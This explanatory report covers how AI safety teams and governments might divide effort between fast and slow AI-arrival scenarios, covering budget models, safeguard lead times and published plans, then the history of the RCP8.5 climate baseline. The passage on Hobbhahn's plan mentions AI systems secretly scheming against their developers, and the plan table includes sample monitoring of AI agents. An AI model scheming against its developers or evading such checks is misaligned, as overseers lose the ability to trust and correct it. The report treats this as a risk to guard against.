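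The best date to plan for therefore depends on a person's role. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start on takeover risk immediately, and MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that this work can reduce the risk by enough in the 2027 case to make up for the less valuable future. But a field with only two years can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. By 2035 there would be more to spend the money on, possibly including large numbers of AI workers about as capable as human researchers and still under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

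For trajectory impact, they tentatively recommend focusing on the 2045 case. Suppose a project would raise the value of the future by 0.02 if a takeover is avoided. The project is worth 0.012 if the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60%, and 0.018 if it is 90%. They expect that chance to be higher at later dates, and they can't tell whether such projects become easier or harder with time.

### What the 30–50% rests on

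Each author estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. They estimated each probability assuming that no AI takeover happens and that the problems in the rows above have been avoided.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
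| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to think values through or to compromise | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Stated value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future will be in the 2027 case differ by a factor of almost five, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about values. This makes little difference to the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratio between the values of the 2035 and 2027 futures. The 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 54% more by MacAskill's.

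The authors chose all these inputs by judgement, and they explain some more fully than others. Taylor's 76% comes from a short calculation about which country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop that country. In the 2027 case, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% if China has it. For the US, the figures are 85% and 22%. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. For the other three rows, Taylor lists considerations on each side and calls the numbers "illegible guesses". MacAskill is particularly unsure about the fourth row.

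Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows about values and about reflection and compromise, which are the least supported. If those two rows were the same for both dates, the advantage would shrink from 29% to 4% in Taylor's estimates and from 54% to 6% in MacAskill's. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not the stated 0.14, so they make the 2035 future worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93%.

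Before the exercise, MacAskill and Taylor thought the future would probably be most valuable if AI came late. Afterwards they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 case highest. Because the result is so fragile, a planner should probably treat the 30–50% as a reason not to assume that fast worlds are worth more, rather than as a measured correction.

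### Breaking even at one in ten

Suppose the safety team gives the 2027 case a 10% chance and the 2035 case 50%, leaving 40% for later dates. Work aimed only at the 2035 case then has an advantage of 5 from probability and 1.3 to 1.5 from the value of the future. To be equally good, work aimed only at the 2027 case has to reduce takeover risk by 6.5 to 7.5 times as much:

(50% / 10%) × 1.3 = 6.5

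(50% / 10%) × 1.5 = 7.5

If a year of the team's work would lower takeover risk by 0.01 percentage points in the medium case, it would have to lower that risk by 0.065 to 0.075 points in the fast case.

Neglect could produce a factor of that size. MacAskill and Taylor note that the effective altruism community, which has provided much of the field's staff and money, has grown by 10–25% a year. If yearly effort on takeover risk grows at that rate from the start of 2026, the total by the end of 2035 will be 8 to 15 times the total by the end of 2027. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, an extra year of work would do 8 to 15 times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one, which is more than the factor required.

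That calculation leaves out the work people did before 2026. Suppose this work is equivalent to five years at the 2026 rate and is useful in both cases. The ratio then drops to between 3 and 5, and neglect alone no longer justifies working on the fast case. The team would need another reason, such as a higher risk of takeover or a better idea of what to do. So people who disagree about leverage may really disagree about how much of the existing safety research will apply to the systems that matter.

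The threshold also falls quickly as the fast case becomes more likely. If the team gave the fast case a 30% chance and the medium case 40%, it would need to reduce risk by 1.7 to 2 times as much in the fast case. A team persuaded by the forecasts from November 2026 therefore needs a much weaker argument about leverage than one that still accepts Ord's longer estimates.

### Dividing a budget

The break-even calculation is about the next hour of work. A team dividing a whole budget also has to consider that each additional person on the same problem adds less than the one before. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumes, the benefit of the next person is

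probability × leverage / people already on the case

The best division makes this figure equal for every case, because otherwise the team could gain by moving someone. The figures are equal when each case's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage. If the fast case has three times the leverage of the others, the team of twenty gets this result:

| Case | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share of budget | People |
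|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 25% | 5 |
| Medium | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 8 |
| Slow | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 33% | 7 |

The fast case gets a quarter of the team, which is two and a half times the share its probability alone would give it. This hedge depends on diminishing returns. If the twentieth person on a problem added as much as the first, the best plan would be to put everyone on the medium case, which has the highest product.

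Leverage means something slightly different here than in the argument about neglect. It has to be measured at equal levels of effort on each case, because the formula already accounts for neglect by dividing by the number of people on each case. If a team raises the fast case's leverage from 3 to 9 because few people work on it, and then applies the formula, it will count neglect twice and give the case half its budget instead of a quarter.

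The 25% figure also depends on all the money and people being available now. If fast AI doesn't arrive, the field will probably get more of both, and these can go to the medium and slow cases. Suppose today's budget is 100 and another 100 will arrive after the date of the fast case. The best total for the fast case is a quarter of 200, or 50, and all of it has to come from the first 100, so half of today's budget should go to the fast case. This restates Cotton-Barratt's central point that only people alive now can prepare for an early arrival.

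However, the calculation assumes that work on the slower cases loses nothing by waiting, and MacAskill and Taylor point out that some of it does. For example, a safety community in China may take many years to build, and a young politician who wins a state office today may hold a national one by 2035. The more of this work the team has to start now, the further the answer moves back towards 25%.

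### Hedging and betting

In his Forethought essay, Ord defines hedging as giving early AI somewhat more effort than its raw probability would justify. People who bet on early AI go further and plan as if it were going to happen. He worries that AI safety professionals may already be doing this. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very early dates than at late ones, but appeals are a poor measure of what people do.

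One way to tell a hedge from a bet is to work out how much leverage a given division of effort implies. The budget formula, run in reverse, gives these values for the leverage of the fast case relative to all the others:

| Share of effort on the fast case | If its chance is 10% | If its chance is 30% | If its chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 75% | 27 | 7 | 3 |

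Putting three quarters of a field's effort into a case with a 10% chance implies that work there does 27 times as much good as work elsewhere. None of the arguments above supports a figure close to that. If the chance is 50%, the same division implies a factor of only 3, which is easy to defend. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same field is hedging or betting only because they believe different forecasts.

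Ord worries that people give up too easily on projects that take five years or more. He used to think there was too little time left to write another book before AI arrived, but he now finds that argument weaker. A book takes about five years to have an effect, from planning it to waiting for readers, and he thinks transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early AI, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

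The size of this discount depends on the forecast. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance within five years should halve the book's value, but the book would still be better than any alternative with less than half its original value. Ord also concedes that the current neglect of AI safety makes immediate work more valuable, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. His argument supports unusually good long projects better than it supports slow research in general.

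People might also do too little for the fast case for a social reason. Cotton-Barratt observed that if someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance, it will usually not happen, and the work will look like a waste of time even if it was sensible. Few people want to spend twenty years on something like that. He suspected that this deters people more than near and concrete dangers attract them. That may have been true in 2015, when worrying about AI arriving early seemed eccentric, but by late 2026 newspapers were writing about it and governments were holding meetings on it, so the pressure could well have reversed.

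### Specialising by role

The best division of effort between early and late dates for the whole field can be wrong for the individuals in it. Delaney argues that people should specialise according to their position, even if they all believe the same forecast. Staff at the leading AI companies and people in key government roles should concentrate more on very early dates, because they can change what happens within months. High-school students should concentrate on later dates, since they will have little influence in 2027 and perhaps a great deal in 2045.

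By this reasoning, a safety team inside an AI company should devote a larger share of its effort to the fast case than the field does on average, because it has access to the models and can change how the company tests them. A university department with the same forecast could reasonably devote almost no effort to the fast case and train doctoral students instead. Assigning five of twenty people to the fast case, as in the budget example, would be right for a team whose skills and position were typical of the field, but the company team's are not.

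Specialisation can go wrong if nobody knows what the others are doing. Suppose the field has 400 people and 100 of them should work on the fast case. If only 60 do, a new recruit at an AI company should probably join them. If 160 do, the recruit may do more good elsewhere, despite being well placed to work on the fast case. Delaney suggests that someone should find out how the field divides its effort between early and late dates.

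Delaney tentatively suggests that people who want a single date to plan around use the 30th percentile, the point by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. He thinks the reasons to act on early dates are a bit stronger than the reasons to act on late ones, but admits that this rule is very simplistic and that in theory people should weigh their effect across all dates. Even someone who leans towards early dates in this way wouldn't plan mainly around a scenario with a 10% chance, because it falls well before the 30th percentile.

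### Small probabilities and huge stakes

Critics sometimes say that this kind of reasoning could justify anything. If the end of humanity is bad enough, even a one in a billion chance of preventing it seems to outweigh every ordinary good. Philosophers call such arguments Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward was infinite.

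The objection is weak when applied to the choice between fast and slow scenarios, because the stakes are enormous in both. Cotton-Barratt only compares ways of reducing existential risk with each other, so the benefits are in the same units. If preventing a takeover is worth a trillion times as much as the team assumed, the value of both options grows by the same factor and the division of the budget stays the same.

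The objection matters more when people decide how much to spend on AI safety as a whole, compared with malaria nets or cancer research, because the size of the stakes doesn't cancel out in that comparison. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are much too high. He says they often count a short-lived reduction in risk as a lasting one, leave out the other dangers humanity faces, and leave out changes in population over time. If he is right, a society might want a smaller AI safety budget, but that alone wouldn't determine how the safety team should divide it.

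A one in ten chance is not tiny, but the chance that one team's work makes the difference is much smaller. If the fast scenario has a 10% chance and the team has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a takeover in it, the combined chance is one in ten thousand. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, responds to the worry that acting on such small chances is Pascalian. He says people don't usually use that word for voting, fighting in a war, or campaigning for a policy that might slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war, and wouldn't use it for a lottery with good average returns and a one in 20,000 chance of winning. These comparisons are fair as long as the small probability has some basis. A voter can estimate the chance of a tied election from past results, whereas the team's one in a thousand would be a guess.

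A planner could still abuse the rule by inventing ever faster scenarios and claiming ever greater leverage for them. With logarithmic returns and a leverage of 3, a scenario with a 1% chance gets about 3% of the budget, and one with a 0.1% chance gets about 0.3%. To keep a quarter of the budget, the 0.1% scenario would need a leverage of 333. Such a high figure is very hard to believe, because leverage doesn't keep rising with speed. If superintelligence were going to arrive next month, the world would be as unprepared as it could be, but the safety team couldn't finish anything in time to help.

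## Turning the fast scenario into an AI safety plan

Once part of the budget is set aside for the fast case, the safety team still has to decide what to spend it on. A safeguard's lead time is the time from starting work on it until it works. The safeguard helps only if its lead time ends before powerful AI arrives, here meaning systems that can do almost all of the company's research. Some safeguards have lead times of more than two years however many people work on them, so they would come too late in the fast case.

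### Which measures would be ready in time

Suppose the team is considering a plan for responding to AI incidents, which takes six months to write and rehearse. It is also considering a two-year security upgrade and a five-year programme to train people in a new field of research. The team still thinks there is a one in ten chance of powerful AI within two years, but one member, convinced by the forecasts of November 2026, puts it at one in two. Their illustrative forecasts are:

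| Powerful AI arrives within | Team's forecast | Faster forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 5% |
| 1 year | 4% | 20% |
| 2 years | 10% | 50% |
| 3 years | 18% | 62% |
| 4 years | 26% | 70% |
| 5 years | 35% | 75% |
| 7 years | 46% | 80% |

The chance that a measure is ready in time is 100% minus the chance that AI arrives within its lead time:

| Measure | Lead time | Ready in time, team's forecast | Ready in time, faster forecast | Ready in time if AI arrives within two years, team's forecast |
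|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-response plan | 6 months | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Security upgrade | 2 years | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| New research field | 5 years | 65% | 25% | 0% |

The security upgrade has a 90% chance of being ready, but the remaining 10% is the entire fast scenario, so the upgrade gives no protection in the case the team is most worried about.

Splitting the work would help if the team could have half the protection working after one year and finish the rest three months late. In the fast case, it would then have a 60% chance of being half protected when powerful AI arrived. Average protection on arrival across the whole forecast would also rise slightly, from 90% to 92%, because having half the protection early would add more than the three-month delay would take away.

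If the team waits a year before starting the security upgrade, the chance of finishing in time falls from 90% to 82%. Waiting is safe only when the warning time is longer than the lead time, as with the sea walls in the Thames plan. A team that expects to recognise the fast case a year in advance can put off the incident-response plan until then, but has to start the security upgrade before knowing whether it will be needed.

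### Measures that depend on speed

The same measure can be essential if AI progress is fast and useless or damaging if it is slow:

| Measure | If powerful AI is two years away | If it is more than ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-response plan and better security | Needed | Still useful |
| People checking a daily sample of what the company's AI agents do | Covers the gap until better monitoring exists | Mostly wasted once better monitoring exists |
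| Research proposals written for AI systems to carry out | Save time when it is scarcest | Out of date before anyone uses them |
| Emergency rules based on today's models | May be the only rules ready in time | May fit later models badly and be hard to repeal |
| A public warning that names a year | May win support for action | Makes the next warning less credible |
| Stopping five-year projects | Frees people for urgent work | Loses results that would have been ready |

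The measures in the first row are the easiest to agree on. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports strong agreement across expert panels on "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without a confident prediction of when AI will arrive. Incident response is a good example. *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 crisis games that RAND, an American research institute, ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Players responded to advances in AI that outpaced governance, and listed the capabilities and written procedures they thought they would need. Games like these can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show that a procedure would work against a real system.

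Fist, Khan and colleagues give a stricter test for government measures in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. One of their five criteria is that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Another is that it shouldn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They found 23 measures that pass, including ways to give the government more information about automated research and to develop technology for verifying agreements between rivals. But a low-regret measure can still come too late. If verification technology takes four years to develop, for example, it has no effect in the two-year case.

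Measures in the last three rows of the table need more care because being wrong about the speed of AI progress does lasting damage. A team that warns that powerful AI will arrive in 2028, based on a 10% estimate, has a 90% chance of being wrong, and if it is, its managers will trust its later warnings less. It can avoid most of this damage by including the 10% in the warning. Lawmakers can limit the harm from rushed rules by giving them an expiry date.

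Stopping a long project is harder to undo. If the team suspends its training programme for two years and then restarts it from the beginning, the programme will be ready after seven years instead of five. By the team's forecast, the chance that the programme is ready in time falls from 65% to 54%, assuming the people who were going to run it haven't found other jobs.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

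Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined an AI company telling him that it expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would follow his plan, as long as the plan didn't delay it by more than three months. In his timeline, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028, and AI can do more than 95% of economically valuable tasks by 2029.

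The fast scenario was Hobbhahn's median forecast, so he was planning for what he expected. He asked readers with later medians to treat it as at least plausible, with a probability above 10%, and concluded that there should be a plan for it. People who think the scenario is unlikely can therefore use the same plan as people who expect it, although the two groups should devote different amounts of resources to it.

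Most of Hobbhahn's assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. He assumed that safety researchers would improve existing tools but make no major breakthroughs, that governments would sign no major treaties, and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. A plan that works under these assumptions doesn't depend on good luck, but it may leave out work that would make breakthroughs or cooperation more likely. The first commenter under the post pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't react in time. A plan built around governments would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, and detailed proposals ready for when politicians become worried.

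Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. One is that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The other is that by the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company can protect its trained models at "security level 4" or higher, which roughly means against most operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. He thought the full set of measures for level 5, the highest, would probably be impossible within two or three years. He also warned that some protections take years to develop but don't feel urgent until they are needed, so they will exist only if a company starts early.

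Security has lagged. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached even a security standard below level 4. If the two companies started now and needed two years, they would miss Hobbhahn's 2027 date by at least a year.

Companies could meet other requests in the plan much sooner, within a few months. Hobbhahn wanted companies to publish their safety plans so that outsiders could criticise them, and their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause development. He also suggested that security staff get new models about three months before the public, to strengthen the company's defences and to test them. Most of these measures would be useful however fast AI progresses.

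He wanted fundamental research to continue but gave it a lower priority, because working out the fundamentals first seemed too risky with so little time. He suggested that researchers might write a hundred project proposals for future AI systems to carry out, instead of running all the experiments themselves. Writing proposals could be an excellent use of 2027 if those systems arrive in 2028, but a poor one if they arrive in 2040.

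A reader objected to his claim that leaving out any top-priority measure would very likely be catastrophic. He agreed that it would be more accurate to say the risk would be higher than humanity should accept. A team that can't do everything has no basis for choosing between measures if all of them are indispensable, but if each one lowers the risk by some amount, the team can start with those that lower it most in the time available.

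### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind prepares for AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about when it will arrive and find it plausible by 2030, but don't say how likely that is. The forecasts they cite vary widely and are for different milestones. One gives human-level AI an 8% chance by 2036, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047.

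Because of this uncertainty, the paper uses an "anytime" approach, which consists of safeguards that a company can quickly add to the way it already builds AI. It leaves out more fundamental research that could take many years, even though such research might eventually make AI safer. The fast scenario therefore determines much of what the paper covers, even though it is not the expected one.

Shah and colleagues also plan for the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. They expect this would leave very little time to react to new problems, so AI systems would have to do more and more of the safety work. Using AI this way could greatly shorten the lead time of research that is mostly thinking and programming, but it would help less with measures that depend on constructing a secure building or passing a law.

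They assume that capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, rather than trying to prepare for every possible speed. Because this assumption limits how much capabilities change from one generation of models to the next, a company can test its safeguards on each generation and plan for the next few, even if they follow each other quickly.

If progress within the current approach to AI becomes very slow, Shah and colleagues expect their safety approach to "fail relatively gracefully", because much of the research would become less relevant but the danger would also be much smaller. That is a good argument for preparing early, but it covers only one way progress could be slower than the plan assumes. If progress continues at a moderate pace and powerful AI arrives in 2040, the danger would be just as great as in the fast case, and the fundamental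 research left out of the plan in 2025 would have had fifteen years to produce results. An AI company can reasonably specialise in safeguards that can be ready quickly, as long as somebody else does the fundamental research.

### Governments have studied the fast case more than they have planned for it

In March 2025, about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop on AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

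Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 combinations for the workshop. In one, AI in 2030 is hardly better than in 2026, and in another it is much better but still short of human level. The other three all involve superintelligence by 2030, controlled by two or more rivals, by a single power, or by nobody. They favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and usually neglected.

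They argue that even if human-level AI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plan. This is a convincing argument for preparing, but it doesn't settle which measures are worth taking. Strengthening computer systems against attack would be useful in all five scenarios. The report also recommends preventing anyone in the world from developing human-level AI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. At 5%, preparing for such a ban would be much easier to justify than imposing it, because a ban would also delay the benefits of AI in the other 95% of cases.

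International agreements have some of the longest lead times, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start building the foundations now. They suggest that countries without leading AI companies write agreements that the United States and China could join later.

Canada's official strategy, published in June 2026, hasn't followed the workshop's lead. It covers the economic benefits of AI at length but has nothing on security or the military, according to RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*. In Britain, GO-Science published its scenarios for 2030 in the same month with the notice "This is not a statement of policy". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, call for a European preparedness plan and consider human-level AI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Officials in all these places can read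 about a fast scenario, but a scenario study doesn't oblige any department to prepare anything by a particular date.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which gives governments a road map with dates rather than a prediction. Under the plan, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, and most countries join a consortium by 2030. AI then stays at the level of top human experts until the end of the 2030s, while researchers learn to make stronger systems safe. *Introducing Plan A* describes a system of inspections that would assure the United States that it could audit at least 98.5% of China's AI chips.

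Under the plan's forecast, companies would fully automate AI research around 2030 without a deal, so a 2029 agreement would come just in time. But four months after the plan was published, Lifland and his colleagues at the same organisation expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If they are right, a 2029 agreement would come about two years too late, and the inspections it depends on would have to start almost immediately.

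### Resilience, and policies for any timeline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rather not base policy on a fast scenario. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever its cause. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because society would then depend on those few never failing.

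A paper from RAND also recommends building resilience, with more attention to how people deploy AI than to how companies develop it. It draws on civil defence and on preparations for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Resilience has an advantage over a plan built on one scenario because it doesn't require predicting the source of a threat. Hospitals with good backup systems can keep working after a cyberattack by criminals, a hostile state or an AI system. Britain's planners had prepared for the wrong disease before Covid-19, which is a good reason to value this advantage.

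Resilience still takes time to build. Suppose a government needs five years to protect all its hospitals against cyberattacks and finishes a fifth of them each year. Unlike an inspection system that works only when it is complete, this programme does some good from the first year:

| | Team's forecast | Faster forecast | If AI arrives within two years, team's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of hospitals protected when powerful AI arrives | 81% | 45% | 12% |
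| Chance that a five-year all-or-nothing measure is ready | 65% | 25% | 0% |

The comparison favours resilience at every speed. But in the fast case, seven out of eight hospitals are still unprotected on average, so a government that takes it seriously would have to speed the programme up or begin with the hospitals that matter most. Resilience outside AI companies also does little to prevent harm from a system inside a company before anyone deploys it. The case for relying on resilience is therefore strongest if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slow.

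Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people focus far too much on timelines. In their view, the risk is already high enough to act on, and a strategy that changes with every new forecast was probably poor to begin with. Like Ord, they think people give up long projects too easily, and they have seen some spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse.

A small revision to the team's forecast is no reason to change course. If everything in it happened six months sooner, the chance of the security upgrade being ready in time would fall only from 90% to about 86%. Switching to the faster forecast lowers that chance to 50%, which is a good reason to bring some of the protection forward. A pause also takes time to prepare. Campaigners can ask for one today whatever the forecast, but governments can't verify it without inspectors, agreed rules and a count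 of the chips. If these take three years, a pause that formally starts next month could be unenforceable until 2030.

### A one-page plan for the safety team

The plan below for the team of twenty starts in January 2027 and uses the team's own forecast. The staff numbers are illustrative and give the fast case somewhat more than the quarter of the budget calculated for a typical team.

| | Expected case | Fast case |
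|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI helps with more and more research, but people still direct it into the 2030s | AI does almost all of the company's research before January 2029 |
| Probability | Half of the forecast falls after 2034 | 10% |
| What the case is for | Choosing long projects | Testing every safeguard, and setting the deadline for the most urgent ones |

The head of the team reviews both probabilities after each new model and can reopen the plan.

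| Measure | Needed for | Working by | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' written agreement on what would make them pause | Both cases | April 2027 | 1 |
| Incident-response plan, rehearsed twice a year | Both cases | July 2027 | 3 |
| Security upgrade, most important half first | Both cases | January 2028 and April 2029 | 6 |
| Daily checks on a sample of AI agents' actions | Fast case | April 2027 | 4 |
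| Safety research proposals for AI systems to carry out | Fast case | October 2027 | 2 |
| Five-year research and training projects | Expected case | January 2032 | 4 |

The team moves people only when it sees one of these signs:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| With two new models in a row, similar research projects take less than half as long as they did without AI | Move two people from the long projects to the security upgrade and review the forecast within a month |
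| AI agents finish most week-long research projects without help | Keep one person on the long projects so that they can restart, move the rest to daily checks, and ask managers whether their conditions for a pause are met |
| AI's effect on the speed of research hasn't grown for a year | Move four people from fast-case work to the long projects |
| Governments or the leading companies begin a slowdown of at least a year that outsiders can verify | Keep the security deadlines and move two people from fast-case work to the long projects |

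The first sign requires two models because an error in measuring one could easily look like a jump in speed. The team may lose several months of warning by waiting for the second model. The plan therefore starts the security upgrade in January 2027, before any of the signs has appeared.

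## How high-end baselines mislead and when to replace them

The safety team wrote a 10% probability next to its fast case and stated the case's purpose. Such notes are easily lost once other people use a scenario. Within a few years of RCP8.5's publication, many users were presenting it as the world's expected future. After its coal assumptions were criticized in 2017, climate researchers took nine years to replace it. AI forecasters have had similar trouble within months. Their experience also shows how easily a planner could give up a fast scenario too early.

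### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 the scenario's own designers, Riahi and colleagues, called RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case", which Kummer (2015) quoted in a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog. Among modellers, "business as usual" can simply mean that nobody adopts a climate policy, but most other readers would take the full phrase to mean a cautious estimate of where the world is heading. Kummer considered RCP8.5 a necessary worst case for careful planning and objected only to scientists who described it as the future without policy.

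The choice of pathways made the mistake more likely. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs without a target for limiting climate change, so it was the only RCP researchers could use to show a world without climate policy. Modellers had published many other no-policy scenarios, and Hausfather and colleagues note that some had total CO2 emissions as low as those in RCP4.5.

Researchers could then compare RCP8.5 with a lower pathway and treat the difference as the benefit of climate policy. Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, call such comparisons illogical because the pathways also differ in how the world develops. Suppose one pathway has 12 billion people and another has 9 billion, and each person emits 5 tonnes of CO2 a year in both. Annual emissions are 60 billion tonnes in the first and 45 billion in the second, which is a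 quarter lower without any climate policy.

In 2019, Hausfather wrote that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5 and that people frequently called it business as usual. *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, an Inside Climate News article about criticism of the scenario, still described RCP8.5 as a glimpse of a "business as usual" world. In 2021, Chris Field, who had co-chaired an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the description as "100% accurate". Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes them and estimates that researchers have published tens of thousands of papers using RCP8.5 or two other high scenarios. That estimate includes papers that used the scenarios without presenting them as likely. Field and McNutt's statement is better evidence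 of how normal the label had become, although it is defensible if "business as usual" means only "no climate policy".

Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Pielke and Ritchie say the competing demands of different disciplines led people to confuse scenarios for exploring extremes with scenarios for judging policy. The two explanations are compatible. A climate scientist who needed strong forcing and an economist who needed a reference for policy could both pick RCP8.5, and someone reading their papers would see no sign that their purposes differed.

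### The 2020 comment in *Nature*

In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They argued that this scenario, RCP8.5, had become less plausible every year as clean energy grew cheaper and coal use levelled off, and that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. They also wrote that the case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on a comparison with a 5°C world.

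A baseline that is too high can discourage people as well as alarm them. A government that wants to limit warming to 2°C and thinks the world is heading for 4.7°C will believe that 2.7°C of warming must be avoided. If the world is actually heading for 2.9°C, the correct figure is 0.9°C, a third as much. The government is more likely to conclude that the goal is out of reach if it uses the higher baseline.

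Two well-known climate scientists, Michael Mann and Gavin Schmidt, were unenthusiastic about the comment. Mann worried about how people would use its argument. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, he pointed out that the comment resembled an earlier piece by Hausfather, which the founder of the Breakthrough Institute had relied on in a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts. Schmidt, writing on RealClimate, proposed ranking criticisms by the changes they would require, from editing a sentence or two to rewriting every paper from scratch. He wrote that if the only result was that people stopped saying "business as usual", that was fine with him but "not very substantive".

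Schmidt's point holds for much of climate physics. A study of how the monsoon responds to strong forcing needs only a different adjective. But if an economist estimates a country's losses in 2100 under RCP8.5 and calls them the cost of doing nothing, the main result is wrong, and changing the label won't fix it.

The label lost its official standing in 2022, when Riahi and colleagues concluded in an IPCC report that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring risks but should not be presented as typical business-as-usual projections. Riahi was the lead author of the 2011 paper that used the phrase.

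### What replaced it in 2026

Work on the new scenarios began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023, and the design went through several rounds of outside comment before publication in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emission trends. They also dropped the lowest of the old pathways, because emissions during the 2020s had already been too high to follow them.

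These are the old top scenario and two of its seven successors, with emissions from Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, and temperatures from Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*:

| | SSP5-8.5 | New high scenario | New medium scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | None | Governments weaken or abandon existing policies | Policies in force in 2025 continue |
| CO2 from fossil fuels up to 2100, billion tonnes | 7,380 | 3,438 | 2,528 |
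| Warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The highest scenarios in the three previous IPCC rounds all led to 4.6–4.9°C, so this was the first fall in four generations of climate modelling. It happened in two stages. The provisional version that accompanied the April paper had 4,349 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in the high scenario, and the final version cut this by another fifth. Between the two versions, Eos reported about 3.5°C for the high scenario.

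The old scenarios lasted so long partly because of the way researchers work. They included a pathway at 8.5 watts per square metre partly so that researchers could compare new climate models with the previous generation. Van Vuuren and colleagues decided that standard experiments are better for this comparison and did not try to match the old forcing levels. The work was also slow. Modellers began producing the old scenarios in 2015, but the climate simulations weren't finished until 2020, when five of the projected years had already passed, and studies of impacts came even later.

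RealClimate explains the change of baseline more simply. No-policy scenarios made sense when governments had done little, but now that they have acted, ranges based on current policies, stated ambitions and possible backsliding are more useful. The new names, such as "high" and "medium", are also plainer than "8.5" because they at least show where a scenario stands in the set.

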